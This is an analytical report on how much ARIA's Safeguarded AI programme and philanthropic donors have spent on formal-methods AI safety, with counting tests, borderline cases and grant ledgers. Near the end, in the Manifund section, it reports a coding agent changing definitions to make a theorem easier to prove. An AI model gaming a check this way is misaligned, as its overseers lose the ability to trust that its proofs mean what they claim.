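This works for a company with one award. Net AI has a 15-month contract worth £501,900, and the lists for four quarters between April 2025 and June 2026 show 12 payments to it, totalling £399,759. Most are between £30,000 and £40,000, just above the threshold. But the lists would omit a team that claimed £24,000 a month, or the University of Pisa if it claimed its £64,560 in four equal instalments.

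Matching payments to programmes by recipient doesn't work for large universities. ARIA paid UCL £78,800 on 17 March 2025. By then UCL had signed ARIA awards for Safeguarded AI, brain interfaces, robotics and climate measurement, and the payment could be for any of them. The same problem affects Oxford, Birmingham and Edinburgh, which are among Safeguarded AI's larger academic recipients.

Ashgro, a US organisation that receives grants on behalf of research teams, has one grant from the programme and three seed grants from the opportunity space. The five payments it received in early 2026 were probably for the seed projects, because its programme grant should have ended in September 2025. Dates can show which grant a few payments like these were for, but a total built this way would leave out most of the universities. The audited accounts are therefore a much better measure of what the programme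 has cost, even though they include the seed projects.

### What the move does to later accounts

The 2025–26 accounts may be the last to give a fairly clean figure for Safeguarded AI's spending. The programme has since joined the opportunity space Trust Everything, Everywhere, where ARIA spent only £322,000 in 2025–26, so almost none of their spending was mixed together.

If ARIA spent £20m on Safeguarded AI and £10m on Scaling Trust in 2026–27 and reported both under the new space, that line would rise more than ninetyfold to £30m. The Mathematics for Safe AI line would fall to the cost of the remaining seed projects. A reader could conclude that ARIA had abandoned the mathematics of safe AI, although it would have spent more on it than before. The accounts would not show how the £30m was split between the two programmes.

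ARIA could avoid this by keeping Safeguarded AI under the old space in its accounts, or by moving last year's figures to the new one so that the two years are comparable. Its labels are currently inconsistent. In June 2026, it filed a £202,324 seed grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under Mathematics for Safe AI, and Innovate UK Business Connect still lists the whole programme under that space in its notice for the October cybersecurity round.

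The registers will show which programme new awards belong to as long as ARIA continues to label them. Increases to existing awards have no label, so they can't be assigned this way, and the £10m joint call will be hard to divide unless ARIA says which programme each project belongs to.

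## Which projects count as formal-methods AI safety?

ARIA has awarded about £65m for Safeguarded AI, of which about £25m went to projects that may or may not count as formal-methods AI safety. Charitable funders have also backed borderline cases, including one organisation that raised about $30m. The comparison depends heavily on which of these cases are counted, so the same tests should apply to both sides.

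### Three tests

The tests run from strict to generous, and each wider count includes everything in the one before it.

- **Narrow count:** the project's stated aim is a proof or calculated guarantee about an AI system, or about something that needs a guarantee because an AI system produced it.
- **Middle count:** the project builds theory, languages or proof tools, and the people behind it say they are building them to make such guarantees possible.
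- **Broad count:** the project doesn't have that aim, but its results could help, and a reader can name the step at which they would. Without this last condition, the broad count would take in every computer chip and most of mathematics.

A clear example is Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker's team, one of nine in ARIA's first round of applications. The University of Oxford says they will provide "formal, quantitative guarantees" for AI systems that manage business processes. They use PRISM, a program that takes a model of a process with random steps and calculates how likely a given outcome is. For example, if a company's AI misses one duplicate invoice in 200, and the clerk who checks its work misses one in ten of those, the company will pay one duplicate in 2,000. It can then decide whether that loss is acceptable. Real models have far too many steps to do this by hand.

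The Oxford project passes the narrow test because it promises a calculated guarantee about an AI system, so its full award goes into the narrow, middle and broad counts. ARIA signed two awards with Oxford in that round, for about £769,000 and £500,000, and hasn't published which one pays for this project.

Small changes to the description would change the result. If the team were only designing a language for other people to write such models of AI systems, the project would pass the middle test but fail the narrow one. One of ARIA's theory awards went to a similar project led by Yoshida. If the team were improving PRISM for engineers who design wireless networks, the project would pass only the broad test, because the improved tool could later be used on AI. A survey of how clerks feel about AI would fail all three tests.

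These tests measure what a funder intended to support. A proof tool built for AI safety but never used would pass the middle test, while a popular one built for mathematicians would fail it. That is a weakness, but we can't tell from a grant description whether a tool will be useful, and the question of who funds a field is partly about intentions.

Whether a project passes these tests also depends on how much its funder publishes. ARIA gave the University of Pisa about £65,000 for a project titled "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics", which doesn't suggest AI safety. The project passes the middle test only because Ammann's programme describes its theory teams as defining languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. If a charity had listed the same project by title alone, a careful reader would probably have left it out.

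### Counting by label

ARIA groups its work under one heading, Safeguarded AI, with one budget, so the easiest way to count it is to include every project under that heading, whatever the project does. Charities have no equivalent heading, so counting their contribution means going through their databases, judging each grant separately and excluding some.

Counting ARIA's funding by label and philanthropic funding grant by grant favours ARIA even if the two sides are identical. For example, if two funders each make ten grants of £1m, six for proofs about AI and four for related policy work, the funder counted by label appears to have given £10m to formal-methods AI safety and the one counted grant by grant appears to have given £6m.

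ARIA's £65m for formal-methods AI safety includes four kinds of award that a strict reader might exclude if they appeared in a charity's database: the social-science teams (£3.1m), a grant to Timaeus (£0.2m), a contract with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (£0.1m) and the cybersecurity projects (£22m). Together they make up nearly two-fifths of the total.

The label also excludes some relevant work. ARIA's separate Scaling Trust programme includes research on provable security for AI agents, and the seed grants in the Mathematics for Safe AI space are outside Safeguarded AI too. Excluding these understates ARIA's funding, but they are probably worth less than the borderline awards that the label includes.

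Recipients' names are also a poor guide. In March 2026 ARIA gave Convergent Research Limited two grants totalling £23.1m to set up focused research organisations, which are small, time-limited institutes with a fixed goal. A US non-profit called Convergent Research helped set up the organisation that develops the proof assistant Lean, so a search by name could count the £23.1m as funding for proof tools. But nothing in ARIA's register suggests that either grant involves Lean. Renaissance Philanthropy, which has a mathematics fund, also has a £13.3m ARIA contract through its UK company, but ARIA lists the contract under "Activation Partners", a group of organisations that help research reach the market.

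### ARIA's borderline awards

ARIA meant the TA1.4 social-science teams to connect the mathematics with the people it would affect. Ammann's programme lists six projects. Matching their institutions to ARIA's registers gives about £3.1m in awards, slightly less than the £3.4m ARIA advertised.

The case for counting projects that study how to combine people's preferences comes from the guaranteed-safe AI framework, in which a specification should encode how much risk society is willing to accept. In a power grid, for example, one group of customers might tolerate a blackout every ten years and another only one every fifty. Somebody has to decide how to combine those preferences before anyone can prove that the AI system respects them. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick is working on that problem using the mathematics of voting, with about £1.15m from ARIA.

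The case against counting them all is that several of the teams aren't trying to produce a proof. The Institute for Law & AI has £34,000 for work on AI systems that follow the law, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, has £153,000 to study how organisations developing advanced AI could govern themselves. Most readers would classify those two grants as AI policy if a charity had made them.

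The six projects are better judged separately than accepted or rejected together. The University of Birmingham's project, worth about £0.6m, passes the narrow test. Its subject is how to verify an AI system's safety without revealing private information. This matters, according to Ammann's thesis, because a regulator may need to check a proof about a system that its owner won't let the regulator see. The Warwick project and two others, on public deliberation about specifications and on formal models of society, pass the middle test, which brings the middle total to £2.9m. The legal and governance projects count only in the broad total.

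ARIA's £186,017 grant to Timaeus is harder to classify because ARIA hasn't published the grant's aim. Timaeus, a research group, studies how structure forms inside neural networks as they learn, using singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that links the geometry of a model's possible settings to how the model learns. In its donation appeal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, the group said its ultimate goal was to design better evaluations of AI systems based on an understanding of their internal structure.

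That would put Timaeus closer to testing than to proof. But proving something about a neural network requires knowing what training does to it, and a mathematical theory of learning could eventually explain that. Ammann may also have paid for something more specific, since Timaeus reported at the end of 2024 that it had broadened its research. Because the grant has no stated aim, it belongs only in the broad count. It is worth about 0.3% of ARIA's awards, so a mistake here would hardly change the total.

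In October 2024, ARIA signed its £85,560 contract with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, without a competition. The contract was very likely for a three-part report on AI chips dated April 2025, though ARIA's register doesn't describe its purpose. The contract ran for six months, which fits the report's date, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) states that ARIA commissioned the report. *Interim Report* (2024), an earlier version by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, lists Aarne as a member of the institute.

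The report proposes adding a processor to AI chips that can produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done or will do. A country could use it to show, for example, that it had kept to an agreed limit on training AI models. The third part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), is entirely about international security uses like this.

The word "guarantee" makes the work sound closer to formal methods than it is. People can trust what a chip reports because the hardware is hard to tamper with, which requires no proof of what an AI system will do. But such a chip could be very useful alongside proofs, for instance by blocking any system without a valid certificate. Ammann lists hardware guarantees next to formal verification in her work on AI assurance. This is a good argument for including the work in the broad count, but a weak one for including it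 in the middle count.

This small contract also shows the label bias. According to the post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute gave about $4m to projects on the same chip technology in November 2024, more than 30 times the value of ARIA's contract. A count that accepts ARIA's money because of its label and rejects the charities' grants as hardware policy would credit only ARIA with funding this work. Whichever count a reader uses, it should include both sums or neither.

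### Does ordinary software count?

The cybersecurity projects are by far the largest borderline case on ARIA's side, because the teams verify ordinary software but ARIA's stated purpose is defence against AI. In her call for proposals, Ammann points out that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. She argues that attackers currently have the advantage because defenders must protect every way in, while an attacker needs only one. A proof that rules out all unintended behaviour would leave no flaw for an attacker to find.

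That is a claim about limiting the harm AI can do, and it fits the field's definition quite well. This kind of work also has an advantage over work on AI models themselves, because a proof about a firewall holds whether or not the AI system attacking it is aligned.

The objection is that the proof would be the same if the attacker were a person. Engineers verified the seL4 kernel long before anyone worried about AI agents, and nobody called that work AI safety. The call covers only what Ammann calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks made by sending data to a system, which she estimates account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. It excludes deception, stolen passwords and tampering with suppliers, although an AI attacker could use any of them.

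The teams have to use AI as a central part of the work, so the proofs will be about something an AI system produced. That is a weak reason to say the projects pass the narrow test, because by the same standard any software company with a coding assistant and a proof checker would be doing AI safety research. A firewall needs a guarantee because people depend on it, whether or not AI wrote the code.

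The strictest reasonable approach is to count the projects one at a time. Ammann's programme has published two examples. Containing AI agents requires a guarantee about an AI system, so it passes the narrow test. Protecting code on Android devices doesn't, so it goes in the broad count. If only one of the eight projects is about containment and its award is average-sized, the narrow count would include about £2.8m of the £22m. The figure could be higher, because the call also invited teams to secure the software that runs AI models and to verify proof tools. ARIA could settle the question by publishing what each project aims to prove and how much it receives.

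### Scaling Trust

Conversely, Scaling Trust is not labelled formal-methods AI safety, but it includes work that would qualify. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) divides the £49.8m programme into open-source tools, fundamental research, and an arena where agents compete and attack each other.

The arena, which has an initial prize pool of £8m, is a form of testing, so none of it counts. Two of the research strands are relevant. In Formal AI Security, ARIA wants to move beyond testing "toward provable guarantees". ARIA thinks the subject still lacks basic definitions, including one for alignment, and most of the work would be to supply them, so this strand passes the middle test. Generative Security is about agents that design their own cryptographic protocols and prove them secure. The protocols need proofs because an AI system produced them, so this strand passes the narrow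 test.

ARIA planned one research centre of £2m to £3m in each strand, and four to twelve smaller research projects of £100,000 to £300,000 across the whole research track. The narrow count would therefore include £2m to £3m of Scaling Trust, and the middle count £4m to £9.6m, depending on how many of the smaller projects are in these two strands. The broad count could add the tools, because some of them would help agents use theorem provers. ARIA planned four to six tool teams with up to £2m each, which brings the range to roughly £5m to £22m.

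Even the largest of these figures is less than half of Scaling Trust's £49.8m budget. So only part of that budget should count on ARIA's side, even though Scaling Trust now shares an opportunity space with Safeguarded AI. Any total that adds these figures to the £65m should note that they come from a call and not from signed awards.

### Borderline money from charitable funders

Like ARIA's cybersecurity projects, the philanthropically funded LawZero is large and its place in the field is debatable. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the guaranteed-safe AI paper, launched the non-profit in June 2025 with about $30m from donors including Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute. That was about £22m at the time, the same as ARIA's cybersecurity awards.

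Its donors are funding what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that would answer questions and make predictions without pursuing goals of its own. One planned use is as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an AI agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm and block it if the estimate was too high.

The guaranteed-safe AI paper calls for a calculated limit on the probability of harm, and Bengio has worked with colleagues on ways to derive one. But a trained neural network would produce that number, and there is no equivalent of the small proof checker to catch its errors. The donations were also for a whole organisation, which has to hire staff and train models as well as work on guarantees. LawZero fits best in the middle count, although a reader who accepts the paper's more modest kinds of guarantee could defend putting it in the narrow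 one.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a US non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, is smaller but raises a similar question. Its theorists want to explain formally why a neural network behaves as it does, using what they call heuristic arguments. These follow strict rules, as proofs do, but can start from a reasonable guess. Suppose a network does something dangerous only when two internal signals are both on, and each is on once in a thousand inputs. A heuristic argument would start from the assumption that the signals are unrelated, which puts the chance of the dangerous behavior at one in a million. If someone then showed that the first signal tends to switch on the second, the estimate would go up.

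This could give a figure for failures too rare for any test to find, which is why ARC's work is close to the field. But an estimate that a new fact can overturn isn't a guarantee. ARC's work passes the middle test because it is theory that aims to produce calculated statements about AI systems. Coefficient Giving gave ARC $265,000 in 2022 for general support, and ARC's total from all donors is higher. At the time, ARC also had a team that evaluated AI models, which later became METR, so not all of its general funding went to theory. ARC also received $1.25m from the FTX Foundation, the charity of the failed cryptocurrency exchange, but that money shouldn't be counted because ARC said it would return it.

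Renaissance Philanthropy and XTX Markets launched the AI for Math Fund in December 2024 to speed up mathematics with AI, not to advance AI safety. In 2025 they awarded about $18m to 29 projects, many of which produce software or data that help AI systems write formal proofs. This work could help safety because a verifier needs something to find its proofs, and AI systems that get better at proving theorems should get better at proving that programs are safe. The fund passes the broad test but fails the middle one. A few of the projects might have a safety aim, but counting the whole fund as AI safety would repeat the label mistake on the philanthropic side.

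Lean is the hardest philanthropic case to classify. It is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and much AI research on proofs depends on it. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops it, has had support from the Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other donors. In 2025 Alex Gerko, the founder of XTX Markets, gave $10m to support Lean and Mathlib, its library of formal mathematics.

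These donors want better tools for mathematicians and for people who verify software, so their gift to Lean belongs only in the broad count. ARIA's awards to companies such as HASH and Ink & Switch are also for proof tools, but they pass the middle test because Ammann wants the tools for assuring what AI systems do. If ARIA's teams come to rely on Lean, the charities will have paid for software that Safeguarded AI depends on, and the middle count will leave out their contribution. A reader who finds that unfair can use the broad count for both sides. Moving Lean alone into the middle count would bias the comparison in philanthropy's favour.

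### Each case under each count

The cybersecurity row assumes that one average-sized project is about containing AI agents, and the Scaling Trust figures are ARIA's plans.

| Case | Sum | In ARIA's Safeguarded AI label? | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six social-science teams (ARIA) | £3.1m | Yes | £0.6m | £2.9m | £3.1m |
| Timaeus (ARIA) | £186,017 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
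| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (ARIA) | £85,560 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity projects (ARIA) | £22m | Yes | £2.8m | £2.8m, plus any work on proof tools | £22m |
| Scaling Trust (ARIA) | £49.8m budget | No | £2m–£3m | £4m–£9.6m | about £5m–£22m |
| Hardware guarantees (Survival and Flourishing Fund, Future of Life Institute) | about $4m | No | No | No | Yes |
| LawZero's founding donations | about $30m | No | No | Yes | Yes |
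| Alignment Research Center (Coefficient Giving, 2022) | $265,000 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI for Math Fund (Renaissance Philanthropy, XTX Markets) | about $18m | No | No | No | Yes |
| Lean and Mathlib (Alex Gerko, 2025) | $10m | No | No | No | Yes |

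## Which philanthropic grants can be identified?

Charitable funders have made at least $6.4m of grants that pass the middle test, in addition to the roughly $30m that several of them gave to LawZero. Another $7.9m went to people and organisations whose work may qualify, but the funders did not state a purpose specific enough to tell. Only one grant of known size, for $35,000, passes the narrow test.

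These totals are minimums. About nine-tenths of the $6.4m comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published list, which covers 2019 to 2026. The ledger has only one or two grants each from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and Manifund, a website where researchers post projects and donors choose which to fund. The ledger doesn't cover the Long-Term Future Fund or the Future of Life Institute's own grants. A funder missing from the ledger may still have funded work in this field.

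### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses

The Survival and Flourishing Fund collects applications, has a changing panel of assessors evaluate them, and recommends grants for donors, mainly Jaan Tallinn, to pay. In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main backer, appeared as a second donor. The fund says its main round that year came to $63.64m, more than twice the upper end of its estimate.

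The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) designed its system to favour applicants that excite at least one assessor over those that everyone mildly likes. Each assessor estimates how much good the next dollar would do at every applicant, and how quickly that value falls as the applicant gets more. Software then takes the assessors in turn and distributes each one's share of the money according to that assessor's estimates. The donor decides how much weight each assessor gets. If one assessor thinks a proof laboratory is the best applicant and the others would give it nothing, the laboratory still gets money.

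In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $213,000 for the Topos Institute, a mathematics institute whose UK and US branches both have ARIA awards. The fund ran three panels that year and also simulated an average assessor. According to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), all of the money for Topos came from a small panel called the Freedom Track. The six assessors on the main panel recommended nothing, and the simulated average produced no recommendation either. A grant on this list shows that somebody on a panel rated the applicant highly, but it is weak evidence that the fund has a view about formal methods.

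The fund's figures are also recommendations made before any award. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) warns that Tallinn may not finalise a grant that is difficult or slow to arrange. Some of the sums are matching pledges, which the donor pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. Topos's 2026 entry, for example, includes $225,000 without conditions and a $418,000 matching pledge. The ledger excludes all matching pledges, which total $478,000 for the recipients below.

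The main list has at least two errors for 2023. It gives $223,000 for Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and $4,000 for Topos, but according to the fund's announcement for that round, larger grants of $1m and $70,000 had already replaced these recommendations. The two errors lower the list's total by $843,000. The problem seems limited to older entries, because for 2024 the fund put the larger sum in its main list wherever the two differed.

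### What a keyword search finds

The fund's list doesn't contain the terms "provably safe", "guaranteed safe" or "world model". It also doesn't include the Beneficial AI Foundation or the Guaranteed Safe AI seminars, two likely recipients. The word "verification" first appears in grant purposes in 2026, in four grants.

| Recipient | Purpose as worded | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| James Payor | "General support of Formal Verification Foundations Research led by James Payor" | $207,000 |
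| Stanford University | "General support of Lean Verification for Safe AI" | $35,000 |
| TamperSec | "General support of hardware security for AI verification and model weight protection" | $598,000 |
| Ulyssean | "General support of AI verification and security tools" | $338,000 |

In AI policy, "verification" often means checking that a country or company is keeping to an agreement, for instance by monitoring its chips. TamperSec works on hardware security and also received money in the fund's 2024 round for chip projects, so its grant belongs in the broad count at most. The purpose of Ulyssean's grant could refer to this kind of verification or to formal verification, and the ledger leaves it out. Counting all four would give a total of $1.18m, about four-fifths of it for the two companies with the weakest connection to proofs.

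The words "proofs" and "formal" in a grant's title can also mislead. In 2022 Tallinn gave $170,000 to a project called Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs. Judging by the title, it aimed to prove that some guarantees can't exist. In 2026 Vanderbilt University received $5,000 for Formal Epistemology and AI Safety. Formal epistemology is the mathematical study of belief and evidence.

Only the Stanford grant passes the narrow test, because its title mentions both a proof tool and the aim of safe AI. The project might turn out to be building tools for other people to use, in which case it would belong in the middle count. The grant is $35,000, so this choice makes little difference to any total except the narrow one.

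Payor's 2026 grant passes the middle test because it is for the foundations of verification. He also received $202,000 in 2025 for "research led by James Payor", and a parallel programme called Lightspeed Grants recommended $266,000 of Tallinn's money for "Payor Alignment Research" in 2023, presumably for the same person. The wording of those two earlier grants is too general to include them in the middle count, but they may well belong there, since he may have been doing the same research in all three years. Part of the growth in 2026 could therefore come from more specific grant descriptions.

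### Atlas Computing

The keyword search misses the largest formal-methods recipient, Atlas Computing, because the fund describes the grant's purpose as "General support of Atlas Computing" and doesn't mention proofs. Atlas, a US non-profit led by Evan Miyazono, received $2,776,000 in the 2026 round, with $2,049,000 from Tallinn and $727,000 from Moskovitz. Only Lightcone Infrastructure and Oath Technologies received more unconditional funding in that round.

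Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* proposes an architecture in which AI systems would have to provide output that people can verify. It argues that formal verification has cost too much for all but the simplest or most critical parts of a system, and that AI could make it widespread in "years not decades". This is close to Ammann's case for ARIA's cybersecurity call. The two programmes share some history, since Miyazono worked with David Dalrymple at Protocol Labs, a technology company. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono*, Miyazono's projects there included the Open Agency Architecture, an early version of the ideas behind Safeguarded AI.

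Schmidt Sciences is paying Atlas to develop an AI tool that generates, reviews and validates formal specifications for computer code. Before anyone spent time on a proof, such a tool could have shown the hospital that its specification for the medicine pump allowed a dose of −20. The project passes the middle test because other people would use the tool to obtain guarantees.

Schmidt Sciences doesn't say how much it granted Atlas, but Atlas's published accounts (Open Collective, *Atlas Computing*) list $300,000 from Schmidt Sciences. This is probably the same grant, though it could be only a first instalment.

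Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, recommended a $100,000 grant to Atlas for "exploration and proposal development". *Atlas Computing*, the grant's entry on the website of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gives no award date and describes Atlas as investigating how formal specifications could steer future AI models. The grant was meant to help Atlas develop ideas for projects that might be funded later. Open Philanthropy filed it under building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks, so a search limited to the funder's technical AI safety grants would miss it. The ledger includes no grants from Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for technical AI safety proposals, so any that funded verification would add to the total.

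Another $805,000 probably came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In an undated update to supporters, Atlas Computing reported having "$800k in-flight in speculation grants from SFF". The fund pays speculation grants before its panel has finished. The fund's list has no entry for Atlas before 2026, but Atlas's accounts show a similar amount, $805,000, from a donor whose name Open Collective shortens to "Silicon Valle...". This is presumably the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, where the fund has a donation account. The update also mentions contributions from Banyan Collective, whose payments start in April 2024, so the $805,000 probably dates from that year.

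Atlas's accounts also list $360,000 under the same shortened name. This money could also be from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but other donors give through the same foundation. The ledger excludes both this amount and $170,000 that reached Atlas through a donor-advised fund.

The large 2026 grant is harder to classify than the earlier ones. In November 2025, *Atlas Computing updates* (Miyazono, 2025) described a new strategy of making it easier for specialists to work on neglected problems related to powerful AI. Atlas had published a list of new organisations that somebody could set up. Some of these may have nothing to do with proofs, and general support could pay for any of them. The fund sends the money through Convergent Research, which fits the new strategy because it helps to set up research organisations. The grant stays in the ledger's middle count because of Atlas's record,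 but removing it would cut the $6.4m to $3.6m.

### General support for mathematicians

Topos has received money through the fund every year since 2020, totalling $2.97m from Tallinn, Moskovitz and Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Only one of the 12 entries has a specific purpose, a $300,000 grant from Tallinn in 2024 to develop CatColab, the institute's software for building formal models collaboratively. ARIA now pays Topos to work on software for Safeguarded AI, and a shared tool for writing formal models is close to what that programme needs. The CatColab grant therefore goes in the middle count, although Tallinn may have wanted the software for other reasons too.

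The other 11 entries, worth $2.67m, are for "general support" or, in 2020, "conditional support". They don't clearly pass the test, because Topos seems to have much wider interests than AI safety. Topos Institute's *Supporters* also lists the US National Science Foundation, DARPA, Mozilla and the oil company Chevron. Some of the $2.67m must have paid mathematicians whose work is now useful to ARIA, but published sources don't show how much.

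Tallinn's $1m for Tegmark's group raises the same difficulty. The fund describes the purpose only as general support. Tegmark is a prominent advocate of provably safe AI, but his group also does other research, including on how neural networks work internally. Tallinn made the grant on his own initiative, and the panel later recommended less than a quarter of that amount.

The least certain case is Oath Technologies, which received $2,975,000 in 2026 through Convergent Research, the same charity as Atlas. The fund does not describe Oath's work. The shared charity is only weak evidence that Oath works on formal methods, but if it does, its grant would nearly double the 2026 total.

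The Alignment Research Center, whose theory passes the middle test, received $2,179,000 from Tallinn in 2022 and $197,000 in 2024. The ledger excludes another $3.2m from 2023 because the fund assigned it to the centre's evaluation team, which may also have received some of the 2022 money.

Readers who count the centre might also count groups that study agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason and choose. Four of them (AFFINE, CORAL, Dovetail and the Eisenstat Research Program) have received about $2.8m through the fund since 2024. Theorems about agents in general could eventually support guarantees about particular AI systems, but the fund's entries don't mention proofs or limits on harm, so these grants fit the broad count better.

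### A proof certificate on Manifund

The philanthropic project that most clearly meets the narrow test is "Formal Certification Technologies for AI Safety", listed on Manifund's *Mirco Giacobbe* page. Giacobbe is an associate professor at the University of Birmingham and runs the company Zeroth Research, and ARIA has made awards to both. He works on certificates, which are mathematical functions that prove a system is safe.

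A proof can put an upper limit on the chance that a warehouse robot controlled by a neural network ever hits a person. It uses a function that gives every possible situation a score of zero or more, and at least 1 whenever the robot hits a person. The proof shows that from any situation, the average score after the robot's next move is no higher than the current score. If the robot starts with a score of 0.02, the chance that it ever hits anybody is at most 2%. If the chance were higher, collisions alone would push the average score above 0.02, which the proof rules out.

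Finding such a function is difficult, so Giacobbe and his colleagues train a neural network to do it. A separate procedure can then check the result. The project passes the narrow test because it would produce a calculated limit on the harm an AI system can do. The ledger lists the project without an amount because his profile doesn't give one.

Manifund also lists proposals that may never be funded. In *formalizing mathematical ai safety research in lean*, a researcher offers to write out theorems from AI safety by hand and have AI systems prove them. The researcher had seen the coding agent Claude Code change definitions to make a theorem easier to prove, which a proof checker wouldn't catch. The project would pass the middle test, but it isn't in the ledger because it is only a proposal.

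### The ledger

None of these grants has a published duration. Where two donors contributed, the amount is their combined total. "Survival and Flourishing" refers to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

| Year | Funder | Recipient | Purpose as worded | Sum | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Survival and Flourishing | Alignment Research Center | "General Support" | $2,179,000 | Middle |
| 2022 | Coefficient Giving | Alignment Research Center | general support | $265,000 | Middle |
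| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing | Topos Institute | "CatColab development" | $300,000 | Middle |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing | Alignment Research Center | "General support" | $197,000 | Middle |
| 2026 | Survival and Flourishing | Atlas Computing | "General support of Atlas Computing" | $2,776,000 | Middle |
| 2026 | Survival and Flourishing | James Payor | "Formal Verification Foundations Research" | $207,000 | Middle |
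| 2026 | Survival and Flourishing | Stanford University | "Lean Verification for Safe AI" | $35,000 | Narrow |
| Undated | Coefficient Giving | Atlas Computing | "exploration and proposal development" | $100,000 | Middle |
| Undated | Schmidt Sciences | Atlas Computing | "an AI tool for generating, reviewing, and validating formal specifications" | $300,000 | Middle |
| Undated | Manifund | Mirco Giacobbe | "Formal Certification Technologies for AI Safety" | not published | Narrow |
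| Total | | | | $6,359,000 | |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund accounts for $5,694,000 of the total, Coefficient Giving for $365,000 and Schmidt Sciences for $300,000. Tallinn gave $4,769,000 of the fund's share, and Moskovitz gave the remaining $925,000, more than twice the ledger's total for Coefficient Giving.

The second table lists grants that would pass the middle test if the recipient spent the money on formal methods for AI safety. All come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund or Lightspeed Grants, assuming the fund did pay Atlas the $805,000.

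| Recipient | Year | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Oath Technologies | 2026 | $2,975,000 |
| Topos Institute, 11 entries | 2020–26 | $2,672,000 |
| Max Tegmark's group at MIT | 2023 | $1,000,000 |
| Atlas Computing | probably 2024 | $805,000 |
| James Payor | 2023 and 2025 | $468,000 |
| Total | | $7,920,000 |

LawZero is missing from both tables because its published $30m in funding isn't broken down by donor. Including it would bring the middle count to about $36m, more than four-fifths of it for LawZero. Tallinn's $4m grant in 2024 to Mila, the AI institute that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal, is probably connected to LawZero. The grant was for a project called Safe AI for Humanity, apparently the name of Bengio's team before he launched LawZero. If so, it belongs with LawZero in the middle count, but it may already be part of the $30m.

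The narrow count looks small partly because of how philanthropists give. ARIA signs contracts for named projects, but Tallinn's donations are mostly unrestricted, so an organisation could spend a whole grant on proving that AI systems are safe without any public record of it. The narrow test therefore puts philanthropy at a disadvantage in the comparison with ARIA. The middle test reduces this problem because it can consider an organisation's stated purpose.

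### Before and after ARIA's first awards

ARIA signed its first Safeguarded AI awards in August 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round was in the second half of that year, but two smaller groups of 2024 grants are not dated to a month.

| Period | Passes the middle test ($000) | May pass it ($000) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0 | 295 |
| 2021 | 0 | 450 |
| 2022 | 2,444 | 1,050 |
| 2023 | 0 | 1,405 |
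| 2024, month unknown | 300 | 905 |
| 2024, second half | 197 | 213 |
| 2025, without LawZero | 0 | 402 |
| 2026 | 3,018 | 3,200 |
| Undated | 400 | 0 |
| Total | 6,359 | 7,920 |

All of the $2.4m that passes the test and predates ARIA's awards went to the Alignment Research Center, whose heuristic arguments give estimates instead of proofs. If the centre is excluded, the ledger has no dated grant before 2024, which would suggest that charities began funding formal methods at about the same time as ARIA, or later. The possible grants suggest an earlier start, since Tallinn and McCaleb had been supporting Topos for almost four years before ARIA first funded it. It is hard to tell whether they were early funders of this field or were simply interested in the mathematics.

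Atlas received 92% of the 2026 total and accounts for almost all of that year's increase. The fund's main round in 2026 was also more than three times the size of its 2024 round, but the grants that pass the test made up only about 5% of the 2026 round.

### What each funder publishes

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it publishes most, but not all, of its recommendations. Its published list omits Atlas's probable $805,000 grant and Payor's 2023 grant, which appears only in the announcement for that round. Lightspeed Grants recommended $9.6m of the $21.3m connected with the 2023 round, so its omissions could matter more than the fund's.

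The list also shows some of the Future of Life Institute's grants, because the institute has sometimes paid for grants through the fund. In the 2024 round for chip projects, which counts only in the broad total, the institute contributed $1m, Tallinn $2.7m and Blake Borgeson $0.4m. Finding any others would require the institute's own grant records.

Schmidt Sciences described the Atlas project without giving a sum or date, and Good Ventures gave the sum but no date. A single entry can't establish whether either funder publishes all its grants, but it shows that the recipient's own accounts are sometimes the only way to find a grant's amount. Manifund, by contrast, publishes projects before anyone has agreed to fund them.

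The Long-Term Future Fund has let recipients opt out of public reports since 2021 (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*, 2021). Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 of the 327 recipients did so (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). Their grants were worth $1.41m of the $13m that the fund recommended, so the public record for that period covers about 89% of the money.

The missing Long-Term Future Fund grants are unlikely to change the overall picture much. The fund's average grant in that period was about $40,000, so even a dozen verification grants of that size would add less than $0.5m to the total. A single unlisted grant to an organisation like Atlas could add more than that.

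## Which donations are undisclosed, and which money is counted twice?

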